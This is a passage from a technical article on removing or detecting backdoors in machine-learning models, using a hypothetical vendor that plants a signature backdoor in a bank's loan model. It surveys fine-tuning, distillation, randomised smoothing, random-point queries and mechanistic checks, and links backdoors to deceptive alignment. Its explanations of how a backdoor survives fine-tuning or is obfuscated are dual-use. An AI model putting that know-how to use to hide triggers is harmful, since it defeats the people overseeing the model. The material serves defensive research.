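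Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. A more serious problem is that the proof shows only that Snoogle ran a particular program, not that the program is harmless. If Snoogle also wrote the program, its last step could attach a signature verifier, and the proof would correctly confirm that this step ran. The bank would have to judge the program itself, but it hired Snoogle partly because it lacks that expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case to future work.

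### Fine-tuning

After receiving the network, the bank can train it a little further on its own data and hope that this disrupts any backdoor. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates the derivative, which is how quickly the loss, a measure of the network's error, would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Each step changes every weight in proportion to its derivative, in the direction that reduces the loss, so a weight whose derivative is zero does not change.

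A signature verifier tends to survive fine-tuning without any special protection. The bank's data contains no valid signatures, so the verifier outputs 0 on all of it. If the verifier's last unit is a ReLU or a threshold unit, slightly changing a weight inside the verifier normally leaves this output at 0, so the gradient for that weight is zero. Fine-tuning then adapts the classifier to the new data without changing the verifier.

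Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a maker can protect an entire network from gradient descent. They turn any network of depth d into one of depth d + 1 that gives the same answers and is about three times as large. The new network contains three copies of the original, which all read the same input. A final threshold unit takes a majority vote of their outputs, each 0 or 1, by testing whether

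$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

Changing any single weight leaves the answer the same. A weight inside one copy can affect only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. If the change is in the final unit, the copies are intact and all agree, so their outputs add up to 0 or 3. The threshold can then move anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting the result. One of the three coefficients can also fall from 1 to −½, because −½ + 1 + 1 still reaches 3/2. Every derivative is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes the network.

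A bank could easily notice this protection. Fine-tuning changes the weights of ordinary networks, so if no weights changed, the bank would have good reason to reject the model. Snoogle would do better to let fine-tuning change the classifier and rely on the verifier's own zero derivatives for protection.

The theorem covers only changes to one weight at a time, which is all a gradient measures. Changing a weight in each of two copies can overturn the vote. The proof also assumes that the loss depends only on the network's outputs, but many training programs add a penalty for large weights, called weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

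An AND unit with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 stops working once both weights fall below 0.75. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01% and leaves the threshold alone, this takes about 2,900 steps. The bank's data keeps correcting the classifier's weights as they shrink, but not the verifier's.

Pruning is a more direct threat to the verifier. It deletes units that contribute nothing on ordinary inputs, including the verifier's last unit, which always outputs 0 on them. Snoogle could reverse the signal so that the unit outputs 1 unless the signature is valid. But a pruning program could also look for units whose output is the same on all ordinary inputs and replace them with constants, which would disable the reversed version too.

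The backdoors hidden in random weights have no separate verifier to protect. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far they can survive gradient descent.

### Retraining from the model's answers

The bank can also discard Snoogle's weights and keep only the model's answers. It collects ordinary applications, records the backdoored model's decision on each, and trains a new network on these examples. This process is called distillation. The new network should not inherit a signature backdoor, for much the same reason that queries don't reveal one:

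1. The ordinary applications almost certainly contain no valid signatures, so the bank gets exactly the examples that the clean model h would have produced.
2. Given the same examples and the same random choices, training produces the same network. The bank therefore ends up with the network it would have distilled from h.
3. Snoogle drew its keys independently of h. A signature made with its signing key therefore has no more effect on the new network than one made with any other key.

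Goldwasser and colleagues support the first step by observing that post-processing can depend only on how the network behaves on untriggered inputs. They use this to explain why a verifier survives fine-tuning. A verifier does not survive distillation, because the new network starts without one and nothing in the data would make training add one. Ngo and colleagues accept that their signature watermark is likewise lost in a copy trained on the model's outputs.

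The new network can still inherit anything that affects ordinary inputs, including the clean model's mistakes. It may also inherit cruder backdoors. If Snoogle's model approves everyone on a secret list, and some of them are among the bank's examples, the new network may learn to approve them too. In the same way, it could learn a trigger that sometimes occurs by chance, such as a loan amount ending in 57 cents.

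The argument also does not extend to the random Fourier features backdoor. Its trigger acts on the same features that the network uses to classify ordinary inputs, so a new network that imitated the old one closely enough might also respond to the trigger.

Distillation saves the bank the cost of labelling data, but the bank still has to train a network. If it lacks the computing power or expertise, it needs a second provider that it trusts more than Snoogle.

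### Adding noise to the input

A bank that can't retrain the model can change how it uses it. In randomised smoothing, the bank runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the results. Suppose the backdoored model h̃ returns a score between −1 and +1 on an input of d numbers. The smoothed model g returns

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde h(x+t)\big],$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the noise t, a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviation σ. (Here σ measures noise and does not stand for a signature.)

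Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any two inputs,

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt 2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

A triggered input close to the original therefore gets nearly the same score. This holds however maliciously Snoogle designed h̃, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from almost the same region. The published proof omits a cross term when it expands a squared distance, but the bound is correct. A direct calculation lowers the constant from e√2 (about 3.84) to about 0.8.

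The second part of the theorem concerns accuracy. It assumes that the correct score changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and that the inputs are spread evenly over a region of finite volume. The average error of g is then at most

$$\text{average error of } \tilde h + 2L\sigma\sqrt d.$$

Both assumptions are about the loan applications and their correct scores, so Snoogle can't violate them by tampering with the model. If they are false, the smoothed model is still robust but may be inaccurate. The bank can check its accuracy on the held-back records.

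More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. Suppose a signature changes up to 513 pixels of a greyscale image by one brightness level each, a distance of at most 22.6. To guarantee that the score moves by no more than 0.5, the bank needs noise with a standard deviation of 174 levels by the published bound, or 36 by the sharper one. Brightness only runs from 0 to 255, so noise of 174 levels would obscure the picture.

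Much less noise is enough to stop a plain signature backdoor, because the signature fails if even one bit is wrong. The bank can randomise the lowest bit of every pixel, which changes each pixel by at most one level. But a maker who uses an error-correcting code can build a backdoor that tolerates more noise than the bank adds.

The bank can only estimate g, because it can't average over every possible t. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to put the estimate within 0.1 of g(x) with 99% probability, regardless of the size of the input. Each decision therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation.

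Smoothing also does not guarantee a correct answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), two of whose authors also worked on the 2022 construction, illustrates this with a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. The company keeps a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The detector can give the wrong answer on a listed person's return and on everything close to it, so averaging over nearby inputs gives the same wrong answer. These inputs are a tiny share of all tax returns, so the detector's overall accuracy barely changes.

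### Querying the model at random points

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the suspect model at random points from the whole range of inputs. They repeat Or Zamir's comparison of removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80 and 45 − 80. The program returns 17 and 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82, because the random number cancels out.

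All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. The user can therefore repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. Sabotaging the program's answer to 37 + 45 would achieve little, because the user almost never asks that question directly.

#### Linear functions

The same idea works if the correct score is close to a linear function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs must be spread evenly over a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. To find the score for an input x\*, which an attacker may have chosen, the defender proceeds as follows:

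1. Pick a random point x in the region.
2. Follow the line from x\* through x to the edge of the region, and pick a second point x′ on it in such a way that x′, considered alone, is also a random point of the region.
3. Ask the model for its scores at x and x′, and extend the straight-line trend between them back to x\*.
4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

Each query on its own is a random ordinary input, so a model with good overall accuracy must answer nearly all of them well. A signature in x\* never reaches the model.

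The second step doesn't pick x′ evenly along the line, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner half of the radius contains only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume. If x\* is at the centre, x and x′ are therefore almost always close together at the far end of the line, where small errors have a large effect.

Suppose the two points are 90% and 95% of the way along the line. The correct scores there are 4.70 and 4.85, which extend back to a score of 2 at x\*. If the model instead returns 4.71 and 4.84, each off by 0.01, the extended line gives 2.37, which is off by 0.37.

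In general, the error grows in proportion to the number of input variables, d. To get an answer within δ of the correct score, the defender needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20d) on nearly all inputs. With ten variables and a δ of 0.1, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within δ of the correct score.

If the real-world labels contain only random noise, the defender can reduce the error further by comparing the model with some labelled examples. This removes the attacker's influence on the average answer, and the error grows as about d^0.9 instead of about d.

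#### Polynomials and parities

For a polynomial of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. The possible error grows much faster than in the linear case.

The third class of functions takes strings of +1s and −1s as input. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which here are products of some of the inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

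$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is τ-heavy if every weight in this sum is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority vote is therefore ½-heavy. A backdoor that changes the output on one input in a million can shift each weight by at most two millionths, so these four parities keep their large weights and the weight of every other parity stays close to zero.

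An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin finds the parities with large weights by querying the suspect model. The defender then ignores those weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. This gives the defender a complete clean model, whereas the line method cleans one answer at a time.

| Correct labels are close to | Queries, for a given confidence | Labelled examples | Accuracy needed from the suspect model |
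|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of d inputs | A fixed number per answer | None | Within δ/(20d) on nearly all inputs |
| A polynomial of degree k in d inputs | Proportional to k + 1 per answer | None | Within δ/(dk²)^k, up to constants, on nearly all inputs |
| A τ-heavy function of d bits | Polynomial in d and 1/τ, once | Enough to estimate the large weights | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |

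These methods are useful only if they take less data or computation than training a new model. Learning a linear function takes a number of labelled examples proportional to d, but the line method needs none. Decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of d are τ-heavy with τ = 2/d. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn functions of this kind from random examples alone, yet a defender who has a suspect model can clean it efficiently. However, the model must already be extremely accurate. When d = 100, it can be wrong on no more than about 3 in a million inputs.

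#### What the defence assumes

In each case, the defender gets essentially the answer that a clean model, chosen independently of Snoogle's, would have given. Snoogle's model only has to be accurate, which the bank can measure. The guarantee would apply however well the backdoor is hidden, even with the kind of disguise that Bogdanov and colleagues achieve, which an observer with unlimited computing power can't reliably see through.

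The demanding assumptions are about the inputs and their correct labels. If the labels had no pattern, the answers at random points would reveal nothing about the correct label at x\*. Even a simple pattern can be hard to exploit. In a unit ball with 100 dimensions, the polynomial 1 − ‖x‖² is about 0.02 at a typical random point but 1 at the centre. A model that always returns 0 is therefore almost right nearly everywhere, whether the correct function is this polynomial or 0. No queries to the model can reveal which value is correct at the centre.

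Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and ask whether similar methods exist for broader families of functions that are common in real data. Photographs do not satisfy the assumptions of the current methods, because they are not spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values.

### Catching a trigger in use

The bank could also leave the model alone and try to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

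1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks an input x\* from this source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and x\*. The defender sees the full description of the function and must decide which pair it has.

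The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input, its exception, and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x\* in advance could choose an f whose exception is x\* and an f\* whose exception is elsewhere. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would almost always see a function with one exception and an input that isn't the exception, and could only guess.

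#### When the defender can win

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The winning strategy is distillation followed by a vote. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, uses these labelled examples to predict the label of the given input, and compares the prediction with the suspect function's answer. It repeats this with new samples and takes the majority result. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs and still have an 80% chance of containing no altered ones. With enough votes, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

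This result, which doesn't depend on signatures, gives some support for retraining from outputs. The general strategy takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples.

For polynomial-size Boolean circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking outputs. To make the backdoored function f\*, the attacker replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at the trigger x\*, stores the wrong output for x\*, and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender can't detect that x\* is a special case or work out what its output should have been.

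#### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Some defences, such as one for decision trees, don't involve learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 20 questions applies to only about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one.

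Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Evaluating the trigger must then take at least 40 questions in total across the clean tree f and the backdoored tree f\*, since otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions in the clean tree, so the backdoored tree almost always needs at least 20 for the trigger. The defender can check for this by running the tree once on an input and counting the questions.

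Christiano and colleagues call defences like this mechanistic, because they rely on how the model reaches its answer. A simple version for circuits would flag inputs that cause unusual patterns of activity at the gates. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a formula that has a backdoor on a single input even though every gate regularly receives every possible pattern. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare case, so a defender may have to simplify a model before monitoring it.

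Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They point out that deceptive alignment has nothing corresponding to the randomly chosen trigger. They also doubt that defences based on learning would help, because a similar learning process would have caused the problem. They consider mechanistic defences more promising but have few examples.

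#### Running a visible verifier

If the bank can see a signature verifier in Snoogle's model, it has a simple mechanistic defence. It can run the same signature check on new applications as on its log, and set aside any with a valid signature before the model makes a decision. This catches every triggered application, because the backdoor works only when the verifier accepts. Removing the verifier would also stop the attack, but running it shows the bank which applications somebody has tampered with.

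Christiano and colleagues give a similar example of a function that looks random except for one special case, which is written openly in its description. No efficient algorithm can learn the function from examples, but a defender can check whether an input is the special case.

The signature backdoor doesn't quite fit their game, because the key holder creates the trigger by altering an input, while the game uses a random ordinary input. The bank's check still works, but only if the bank can identify the verifier. If Snoogle has obfuscated the model, the bank may have nothing it can run separately. It can still randomise the lowest bits of every image, since that requires no knowledge of how the model works.
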